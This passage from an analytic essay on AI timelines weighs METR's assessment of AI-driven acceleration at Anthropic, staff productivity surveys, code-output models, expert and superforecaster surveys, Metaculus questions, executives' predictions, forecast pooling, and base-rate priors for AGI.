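Outsiders can check very little of this. METR wrote about 100 pages, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including analysis of the bottlenecks. METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details are commercially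 sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster.

Even the full evidence might not settle the question. In *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German repost of METR's text, METR admits that much of the redacted evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine it. METR also concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. It takes no money from AI companies, but it needs their permission to see anything, and one co-author received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project.

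Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold speedup. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company reaches it when capabilities improve, or it expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast about recursive self-improvement. A measurement with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In a later filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had crossed the threshold.

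### Objections to the doubling

Toby Ord finds a smaller acceleration in the same test scores. Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. His explanation could be right even if METR is right about training compute, because a company can stay on its long-run trend while using much more compute for one run than for the last. If AI caused 80% of Ord's smaller acceleration, it multiplied the pace of progress by only 1.3.

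METR repeated its analysis with other statistical methods, with other benchmarks, and with some models left out, and almost every version gave a figure of about two. These checks make a statistical fluke less likely, but they don't address Ord's objection, because he accepts the scores and disputes what caused them. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic did not redact. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. That is a good reason to put some weight on METR's judgement, but people outside Anthropic can't use that evidence to choose between 1.4 and 2.

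Other companies' results suggest a lower figure for the industry as a whole. Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when METR compares Anthropic's models with rivals' models instead of with Anthropic's earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models were less tuned to the tests. OpenAI published its own study in mid-November and found only a small increase in the pace of progress on a measure similar to METR's, although many of its employees use AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. If AI's help alone had doubled Anthropic's pace, one would expect a rival with comparable models to see a larger increase. However, the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and was convinced.

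METR lists reasons the estimate could be too high or too low. AECI mostly covers tasks with checkable answers, where AI may improve fastest, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison. But the index has sometimes understated real-world effects. For example, models' scores on mathematics benchmarks have not started rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems. A single estimate for AI companies in general should probably be below two.

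### Why people overestimate their own speed-up

The 12-fold figure comes from Anthropic's informal Slack polls of its staff. METR treats them as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not necessarily speed up the company as much. Earlier figures were lower. A LessWrong thread by wunan records the gains heavy users reported for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says the October 2026 figure was double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before.

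| When | Claude model | Self-reported gain in productivity |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 2 times (median), over 3 times (mean) |
| March 2026 | Mythos Preview | 4 times (median) |
| Mid-2026 | Mythos 5 | about 6 times |
| October 2026 | best unreleased model | about 12 times |

The polls asked different groups, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Even so, it's hard to believe that research productivity rose several-fold in under a year while the pace of progress roughly doubled.

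A 2025 METR trial is the best-known reason to distrust such reports. Joel Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers, who brought 246 tasks from mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI use on each task. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of almost 40%. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the results.

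Those developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so we can learn almost nothing from the slowdown about AI in late 2026, but the size of their misjudgement is more useful. They thought they were working at 1.25 times their normal speed but were actually working at 0.84 times, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made an error of the same size, their 12-fold gain would be 8-fold. That is still far above the change in the pace of progress, so misjudgement on this scale explains only a small part of the gap.

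By 2026 METR could not repeat the trial properly because, according to Kwa (2026), AI had become so helpful that developers' preference for using it ruled out a randomized trial. A trial limited to people and tasks that can do without AI would leave out the cases where it helps most. The remaining evidence is weaker. In METR's survey of a wide range of engineers and researchers, respondents reported working about twice as fast with AI on average. But METR (2026) warns that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately, and that data from everyday use suffers from selection effects. A few days earlier, METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey cited in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, its coarse questions and the way the company framed them.

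People can also time themselves correctly and still overstate how much AI helps. An engineer who uses AI to build a data viewer in one hour instead of twelve has sped up that task 12-fold. But if the viewer wasn't worth twelve hours of work, the engineer wouldn't have built it without AI, and the benefit is much smaller than eleven hours saved. Tom Cunningham of METR calls such tasks "Cadillac tasks". Kwa gives examples from METR itself, such as building a tool to draw a project's dependencies and reworking an entire statistical method for one check.

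### What eight times as much code implies

Counting code is one way to measure productivity without asking people how productive they feel. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company merged 8 times as much code per person per day as it had from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Kwa asks how large the true gain could be.

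He treats a researcher's output *Y* as a combination of code, $q_n$, and everything else the job involves, $q_o$, such as thinking, planning and writing:

$$Y = q_n^{\beta}\, q_o^{1-\beta}$$

Here β is the share of working time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa takes to be half. If AI doesn't help with the other half of the job and code output rises by a factor of *M*, total output rises by a factor of $M^{\beta}$. So 8 times as much code makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

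This formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. If research needs the two in nearly fixed proportions, extra code should be worth much less. Kwa therefore repeats the calculation with a more general formula, in which σ measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other and *g* is how much more code a researcher writes in an hour:

$$U = \left[\beta g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}, \qquad M = \frac{g^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}$$

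*U* is the gain in the researcher's total output. Nobody outside Anthropic knows *g* or σ, but *M* is 8, and for any given σ that determines both *g* and *U*:

| σ | Code per hour, compared with before AI | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

In the top row, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers spend less time coding. They can produce 8 times as much code only if AI has made coding extremely fast, which also frees hours for the rest of the job. In the bottom row, code can replace other work, so researchers code most of the time, and the 8-fold rise implies a modest speed-up per hour. The gain in total output is almost the same in both rows. If σ were zero, meaning code and other work had to be combined in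 strictly fixed proportions, code output could never have more than doubled.

The result is so stable partly by coincidence. For σ near 1, the effect of changing σ is proportional to

$$-\ln M + \frac{(\ln M)^2}{2}$$

which is zero when *M* is e², or about 7.4, and 8 is close to that. If Anthropic's code output kept growing to 30 times the old level, the same calculation would depend heavily on σ.

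The estimated speedup depends heavily on β, the share of researchers' time that coding used to take. Kwa sets β at 50% but says a fuller analysis should vary it. The speedup is 1.9 times if β is 30% and 4.3 times if β is 70%. The estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 times if AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code.

The rise in code output may also overstate the gain. Developers in the 2025 trial wrote more lines when they could use AI, though METR could only narrow the factor to between 1.2 and 2.6. If AI makes Anthropic's code 1.8 times as long for the same function, the 8-fold rise is really 4.4-fold, and the gain per researcher drops to about 2 times. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, and output per person still rose from 2.5 times the old level then to 8 times the old level by mid-2026.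 Researchers may also be writing code of little value, or writing more code because coding with AI is fun. Kwa settles on a gain of about 2.5 times, though some of his METR colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

Counting code doesn't show whether AI helps people find more good ideas. A commenter on Kwa's post objected that people at their company now test many more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before. An Anthropic researcher quoted by Rodriguez had the opposite experience, and credited some very promising directions to people who "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". It matters a great deal which experience is more typical of AI research, because trying more ideas speeds up progress only if it also turns up more good ones.

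### From faster researchers to faster progress

Research also takes computing power, and AI coding tools don't give a company more chips. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggests, as a rough rule, that the pace of research rises with

$$(\text{labour speed-up})^{0.55} \times (\text{increase in computing power})^{0.45}$$

Holding computing power fixed shows how much a labour speed-up would add by itself:

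| Estimate of the labour speed-up | Size | Implied pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa's central estimate, mid-2026 | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| Anthropic staff, March 2026 | 4 times | 2.1 times |
| Anthropic staff, October 2026 | 12 times | 3.9 times |

The last row is well above METR's range, which is another reason to think the Slack polls overstated the gain. The fourfold claim also seems too high. If it had been a true measure of research labour, Anthropic's research would have been going more than twice as fast by March, but in April the company's report on Mythos Preview described the acceleration as "well short of" a doubling.

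When Anthropic published the fourfold claim, Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that he would radically shorten his timelines if it were true. He thinks careful surveys of company staff are among the best ways to measure such effects, but he complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear what it had measured or how much it believed the result, and had published almost nothing about the survey. At about that time, he estimated in *My picture of the present in AI* that AI made research engineering 1.6 times as fast at OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year. After METR's report, he said he had been seriously wrong about how much AI would speed up research in 2026.

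The lower estimates are fairly consistent under Greenblatt's rule. METR's figures imply that AI multiplies the pace of progress by about 1.7, which would require a labour speed-up of about 2.5 times, the same as Kwa's central estimate. The close match is partly luck, because Kwa's figure is for the spring and covers only the help from coding agents, METR's is for October, and the exponents in Greenblatt's rule are guesses. But the comparison shows that researchers can produce far more code, and feel even faster, while the company's progress less than doubles.

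### Cotra's extrapolation

The day after METR's report appeared, Cotra argued that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation and had not seen the unredacted report.

Rodriguez uses a simple sequence to show how a forecast can be so short. In the year to October 2026, Anthropic made two years of progress at the old pace. Suppose it makes the next two years' worth in six months, the two after that in three months, and the two after that in six weeks. Each round takes less time than the last, as in the accelerating case of Eth and Davidson's toy example. If the time keeps halving, ten years' worth of progress would arrive in less than a year.

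The result depends on how much each two years' worth of progress raises the pace:

| Each two years' worth of progress multiplies the pace by | Time for the next ten years' worth of progress |
|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 21 months |
| 1.25 | 2.7 years |
| 1 (the pace stays at twice the old one) | 5 years |

METR's main figure gives only one average growth rate for the whole period since October 2025, so it can't show which row is right. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have increased further in recent months, but outsiders can't examine those signs.

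A twelve-month forecast also depends on AI having caused the acceleration. Any other causes of its start in late 2025, such as hiring or a research breakthrough, will not necessarily recur each time the models improve. The forecast also depends on AI's contribution continuing to grow in proportion, including in the parts of research where AI is now weakest. There is some evidence of such growth. Early in 2026, Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research work from start to finish, and by August it was doing about a quarter under human supervision. But METR concluded that AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

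Finally, computing power for experiments and the supply of good ideas must not run short as research speeds up. METR did not foresee such a shortage within a year, but it was considering a company whose research pace had doubled. The top row of the table reaches eight or sixteen times the old pace within months, and a company moving that fast would need experimental results far faster than its chips now deliver them. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the feedback was still below the self-sustaining threshold, which is also weak evidence against the top row.

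*Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, an August 2026 note for METR by Cunningham and Nate Rush, looks beyond benchmark scores to public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms, and examines whether language models had raised the rate. Discoveries are real results, so they avoid the worry that AECI rewards only tidy tasks. But they are a poor test of Cotra's extrapolation. A burst of new proofs or software flaws can come from one model becoming good enough to find them, whether or not its developer is improving models any faster. Better algorithms can feed back into AI research, but companies keep many of their best ones secret. Any record that ends in August also misses most of the period when Anthropic was using its newest unreleased models.

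Anthropic's own scores will soon provide a better test. If the pace of progress is doubling with every two years' worth of progress, the company's models should gain as much on AECI between October 2026 and the end of April 2027 as they did in the whole previous year. They should gain about half that much if the pace has stayed at twice the old one.

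## Using surveys, forecasting contests and insiders' statements

Trend lines and models leave out much of what people know about AI, such as the problems researchers meet every day and the unreleased systems only company staff have seen. Surveys, forecasting contests and company leaders' statements capture some of that knowledge. Few of these opinions come with reasoning that a reader can check, so their value depends on who gave them, the exact question they answered and how accurate those people's earlier forecasts were.

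### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in October 2023 with 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading venues. One group estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", whether or not anybody would use them. Their pooled answer was a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047. Another group answered the same question about every occupation, and their pooled answer was 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116.

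The 50% dates for the task and occupation questions are 69 years apart, even though an occupation is a set of tasks and the two events should be nearly the same. The occupation question came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may have made full automation seem harder. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues do not know whether either difference explains the gap.

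The answer format also affected the results. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for several fixed years, while the rest gave years for several fixed probabilities. For the task question, the 50% date was 34 years away in the first format and 17 in the second. Grace and colleagues weighted the formats equally, which is sensible because nobody knows which is more accurate. But anyone who uses the survey should treat these gaps as part of the uncertainty, because 2047 on its own looks far more precise than the answers it is based on.

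Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, then averaged the curves to get a distribution. The averaged curve for tasks implies a hazard of about 3% a year between 2027 and 2047, similar to that in Cotra's 2020 model.

Survey estimates have shifted over time, and the choice of respondents can affect them. An earlier survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), found a 50% date between 2040 and 2050. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that 72 of the survey's 170 respondents came from a conference on AGI, and only 29 were among the 100 most cited AI authors. The conference group also had the highest response rate. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to attend such a conference, so the result was probably biased toward earlier dates.

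*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reduced this problem by inviting everyone who had published at two major conferences, and 21% replied. For another survey, Grace and colleagues offered $50 after a trial showed that payment raised the response rate, but only 15% of the people they contacted took part. They found no sign that the other 85% would have answered differently enough to change the results much. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) covers a 2019 survey and a follow-up that year with some of the 2016 respondents. Their pooled 50% date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was so small that this could be chance.

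| Survey | 50% date for machines matching or beating people at all, or nearly all, tasks |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2019 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2047 |

The forecast date hardly moved for six years, then jumped 13 years closer in one year, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Researchers' opinions evidently respond more to dramatic events than to steady progress. In 2023 they still expected it to take 27 years for AI to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Shivam reports in *AI singularity explained* that in July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 model helped produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for decades. Although the model only helped, the result suggests that 27 years was much too long.

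### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The eighth round of this survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), ran in April and May 2026 and covered AGI. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI on sale to customers that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour.

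The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If so, the median date was 2050. Multiplying by 80% turns this conditional forecast into a rough overall one:

| By the end of | Probability if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

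The overall probability reaches 50% in the late 2050s. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047.

The same round had a question closer to transformative AI. Experts gave an average 24% chance that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as agriculture, and 11% that it would rank with the rise of humans. These add up to 35%, which implies a hazard of about 3% a year, or roughly 9% over three years. The 35% is higher than their probability of AGI by 2039, so some panellists may expect AI to transform the world without passing the AGI test. But the 35% is a sum of averages, while the AGI figures come from medians, which a few very high answers affect much less.

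The panel's near-term forecasts for AI have been too cautious. At the start of the round, the highest time horizon METR had measured at 80% success was 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to reach 8 hours by 2030 and superforecasters by 2028, but at METR's slower doubling time of 196 days, it would do so in August 2027. Both groups expected about 3.5 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

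LEAP has also had trouble with wording. Its 2025 report said the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In fact the survey had asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of progress, as titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, explains. Suppose an expert thinks 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% will choose it wrongly if it isn't. Someone who believes the chance of rapid progress is 23% should then answer

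$$0.23 \times 0.9 + 0.77 \times 0.2 = 36\%$$

An expert who held this view of the panel and answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only a 4% chance. Many respondents probably misread the question and gave their own probability of rapid progress, so nobody can tell what the 23% means.

The institute corrected the report but defended such questions, saying it can score them later, whereas people in 2030 may still disagree about whether progress was rapid. titotal suggests asking experts directly for their own probability and adding a separate question that can be scored. The suggestion also applies to the 2026 AGI question, which asks when most panellists will agree that AGI exists, because they might take years to agree.

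Yarrow Bouchard, who first spotted the problem, also objected to the options. Even the "slow" scenario had AI doing fairly standard household and factory tasks by 2030, and Bouchard put the chance of that much progress below 0.1%. Offering it as the slowest case could have made faster progress seem normal. Asking some respondents about each scenario separately would test for this effect.

### Professional forecasters' record on AI

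Superforecasters have a better record than most experts on general questions, but they have underestimated AI. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked superforecasters and experts to predict scores on three AI benchmarks, and when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold standard in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened:

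| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On each question in the table, the experts assigned the true outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four questions were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. But they aren't, because anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would have got all four wrong. If the four results amount to a single surprise, the evidence favours the experts by only about 3 to 1. That is still a reason to give more weight to people who know the subject, at least on AI.

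The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions that have resolved, which covered subjects from AI to renewable energy. The group medians were much more accurate than individual forecasters but didn't beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. A trend line is therefore a better starting point than a panel for forecasting AI capabilities over the next year or two. A good short-term record also doesn't show whom to believe about the long term, since accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's views of risks over the century.

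In the same contest, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists, and AI experts gave 9%. By 2026 the order had reversed, and superforecasters in LEAP gave slightly earlier dates than the experts did.

### Forecasts that depend on what AI can do

A conditional question can show where a disagreement lies. In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reported a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. In the study, 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed, meaning that effective compute would multiply by at least as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That two-year period would have to begin by the start of 2027.

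The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Participants also estimated its likelihood if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The experts' median hardly changed, at 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Their disagreement was therefore mostly about whether AI would become that capable, a question future tests can settle. High scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day, would have persuaded neither group, since many participants already expected them by 2027.

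A reader can combine such answers with a probability for the condition to get an overall probability. For example, someone might think AI has a 70% chance of passing the month-long test, and give a threefold acceleration an 18% chance if AI passes and a 2% chance if it doesn't. Their overall probability of a threefold acceleration should then be 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.02, or about 13%.

The groups still disagreed widely about what fast progress would do to the world. The experts' median probabilities were above 18% for each of four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters' medians were all below 0.5%, and assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. Many experts took a threefold acceleration to mean AGI, while superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to hold back its effects. Transformative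 AI is defined by its effects, so people who agree on when AI will automate research could still give very different dates for transformative AI. The exact medians mean little because there were only 18 participants and some of their estimates differed by several factors of ten.

### Metaculus's questions on AGI

Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, has two long-running questions on AGI. For "weakly general" AI, a single system has to meet four requirements:

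- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Prize's silver award, by convincing judges in a text conversation that it is human
- score at least 90% on a hard version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader knows what a pronoun refers to
- match the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data
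- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

Around mid-2026 Metaculus showed a median of 23 June 2028, with a range from November 2026 to March 2032.

The other question, on "general" AI, is more demanding. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose it as a machine. It must control a robot that assembles a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions. It must also score at least 75% on every subject in MMLU and 90% on average, and solve 90% of the interview-level programming problems in APPS on the first attempt. The median forecast on Metaculus was August 2032, in an undated reading from about the same period.

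Neither date is a forecast of transformative AI. The 2032 median partly reflects when forecasters expect robots to be able to handle small parts, so an AI could automate AI research without meeting that question's criteria. The 2028 median may include time for somebody to run an old-fashioned Turing test or train a general system on an Atari game. For a forecaster who wants a date for the Automated Coder, these questions are useful at most for seeing whether opinion is shifting. People who forecast AGI are also self-selected and can usually see the current median, so hundreds of their forecasts may provide much less information than hundreds of independent opinions.

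### AI as a forecaster

AI systems now forecast about as well as professionals on questions that resolve soon. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to humans and machines, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In the latest direct comparison, from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is not statistically significant. Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. As recently as February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professionals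 by mid-2027.

The ForecastBench result is less certain than the contest results. Superforecasters last answered its questions in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate their scores. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that an AI tied to market prices moves whenever the market does, even when the market is overreacting. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but some evidence supports its worry about copying. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A fairer test would hide the price, or score only what a forecast adds to it.

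None of this shows that AI can predict when transformative AI will arrive. All 297 questions in the spring contest run by Metaculus (2026) resolved by May. Even superforecasters have proved their skill mainly on questions that resolve within months. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* adds that, about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, and that specialists still think it trails the best humans on them. For now, AI forecasters are most useful for predicting near-term inputs to a timeline, such as chip sales or the chance of a government pause.

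### What the heads of AI companies predict

Company leaders have seen models that the public has not, but they often word their claims too loosely for anyone to check. Shivam's article collects several examples from 2026. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in March that AGI had effectively arrived. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in May that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity", and OpenAI's Sam Altman said in July that we were already in the singularity. The term originally meant a point at which machines design ever better machines, faster than people can follow. The computer scientist Stuart Russell doubts that Altman believes this has happened, since Altman had recently given March 2028 as the date by which AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research.

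Predictions that give a date and a recognisable event are more useful. At Davos in January 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said a model might do all of a software engineer's work from start to finish within 6 to 12 months, as Hindustan Times' *WEF 2026* (2026) reports. He also stood by his earlier prediction of an AI at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields by 2026 or 2027, saying it would not "be that far off". In February, OpenAI's Sam Altman said early superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, but added that he could be wrong, according to The News International's *OpenAI Sam Altman predicts AI superintelligence by 2028* (2026).

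"Might" and "may" don't give the probability a forecaster needs. If Altman meant a 50% chance by the end of 2028, the implied hazard is about 21% a year, but if he meant 25%, it is about 9%. Unless he gives a number in an interview, the best a reader can do is try both estimates.

Company leaders also have reasons to sound confident, since short timelines attract investors and staff. People who warn about AI have incentives too, because an urgent danger attracts attention and donations. One check is to compare a company's public predictions with its financial plans. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* noted that Anthropic expected revenue of $34.5 billion in 2027, which seemed small for a company predicting AGI by then. The comparison was reasonable, but Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $30 billion in early 2026, so its plan proved too cautious. Statements that could harm the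 speaker's interests also deserve more weight. In July 2026, more than 1,100 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia asked governments to prepare ways of slowing AI development, which could hurt their employers. The request suggests that they take rapid progress seriously, but it doesn't show when they expect transformative AI to arrive.

The best way to deal with insiders' private information is to let outsiders see it. With access to Anthropic, METR found support for the company's claim that its progress had sped up, but also reasons to distrust the 12-fold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Where outsiders have no such access, a company leader's forecast deserves some extra weight because the leader may know things they don't, but less for events that depend on other people, such as how quickly businesses adopt AI.

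### Averaging opinions

One way to combine forecasts is to average the probabilities. Another is to average the odds, usually by taking their geometric mean:

$$\text{pooled odds} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $p_i$ is each forecaster's probability and *n* is the number of forecasters. If one forecaster says 50% and another says 1%, their odds are 1 and about 0.01. The geometric mean of those odds is about 0.1, or a probability of 9%, whereas averaging the probabilities gives 25.5%. Lowering the second forecaster's figure to 0.1% cuts the odds-based result to 3% but the average only to about 25%.

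The choice affects a whole timeline. Suppose one forecaster has a median of 3 years and another a median of 30, each with a constant hazard:

| Years from now | Early forecaster | Late forecaster | Average of probabilities | Average of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 7% | 28% | 21% |
| 8 | 84% | 17% | 51% | 51% |
| 20 | 99% | 37% | 68% | 88% |

Both methods put the pooled median just under 8 years away. Averaging the two medians would give 16.5 years, which would badly understate the chance of an early arrival.

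Averaging probabilities is right if one of the forecasters has the correct picture and nobody knows which. Averaging odds makes more sense if extreme answers come from strong evidence. On AI, forecasters have given very low probabilities to things that soon happened, such as the superforecasters' 2.3% chance of an AI winning Olympiad gold, so a single confident sceptic shouldn't pull the result down as far as averaging odds would allow. For a three-year plan, averaging probabilities is the safer default. Over 20 years, it may leave too much probability on a very long wait.

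Adding more forecasters helps less than it seems to when they make the same mistakes. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares 15 forecasts on a shared definition. Five come from people or organisations that worked on AI 2027: Kokotajlo, Lifland, Jurkovic, Thomas Larsen and FutureSearch itself. If the errors of *n* forecasters all have correlation ρ with one another, their average is only as reliable as that of

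$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, 15 forecasters are worth 1.9 independent ones, and 2,778 are worth just under 2.

When forecasters hold separate evidence, averaging creates the opposite problem, because any average understates what they jointly know. Suppose two people start from even odds, and each finds different evidence that raises the chance to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Together their evidence implies odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. If both had instead read the same METR report, the combined estimate would still be 80%. These cases look the same in a list of medians, so surveys should also ask people what evidence they relied on and what they thought before they saw anyone else's forecast.

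## Combining the evidence into one distribution

Trend lines, models of AI research and surveys give different dates, but planners need one probability for each year. A forecaster can get it by taking a weighted average of the probabilities from each method. It helps to begin with a base rate, which is the probability someone would give AGI without any of this evidence. Comparing the forecast with the base rate shows how much of it comes from what people have learnt about AI.

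### A base rate from 70 years without AGI

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, the year usually taken as the start of AI research. Since then, this person has learned only how much effort has gone into the research and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

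The classic tool for this problem is Laplace's rule of succession. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and starts by assuming that every value of that chance is equally likely. After *n* failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2). Applied to AI, the rule implies that researchers in 1956 should have expected AGI within a year with 50% probability and within ten years with 91%. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast, so Davidson lets the forecaster choose the first-year chance. If that chance is 1/*N*, the chance for the next year after *n* failures is

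$$E(p) = \frac{1}{N + n/v}$$

The larger the number *v*, which Davidson calls virtual successes, the less the forecaster lowers the first guess after each failure. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to his report, gives an example with a first-year chance of 1 in 100. After 100 failures, the chance falls to 1 in 200 if *v* is 1, but only to 1 in 110 if *v* is 10. Davidson mostly sets *v* to 1.

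His central estimate of the first-year chance is 1 in 300. By 2026 there had been 70 years without success, so the chance for the next year is 1/370, or 0.27%. With *v* at 1, the chance of success within the next *k* years is

$$P(k) = \frac{k}{N + n + k - 1}$$

which gives 3/372, or 0.8%, over three years and 10/379, or 2.6%, over ten. Other first guesses give other results:

| First-year chance | Within 3 years | Within 10 years |
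|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
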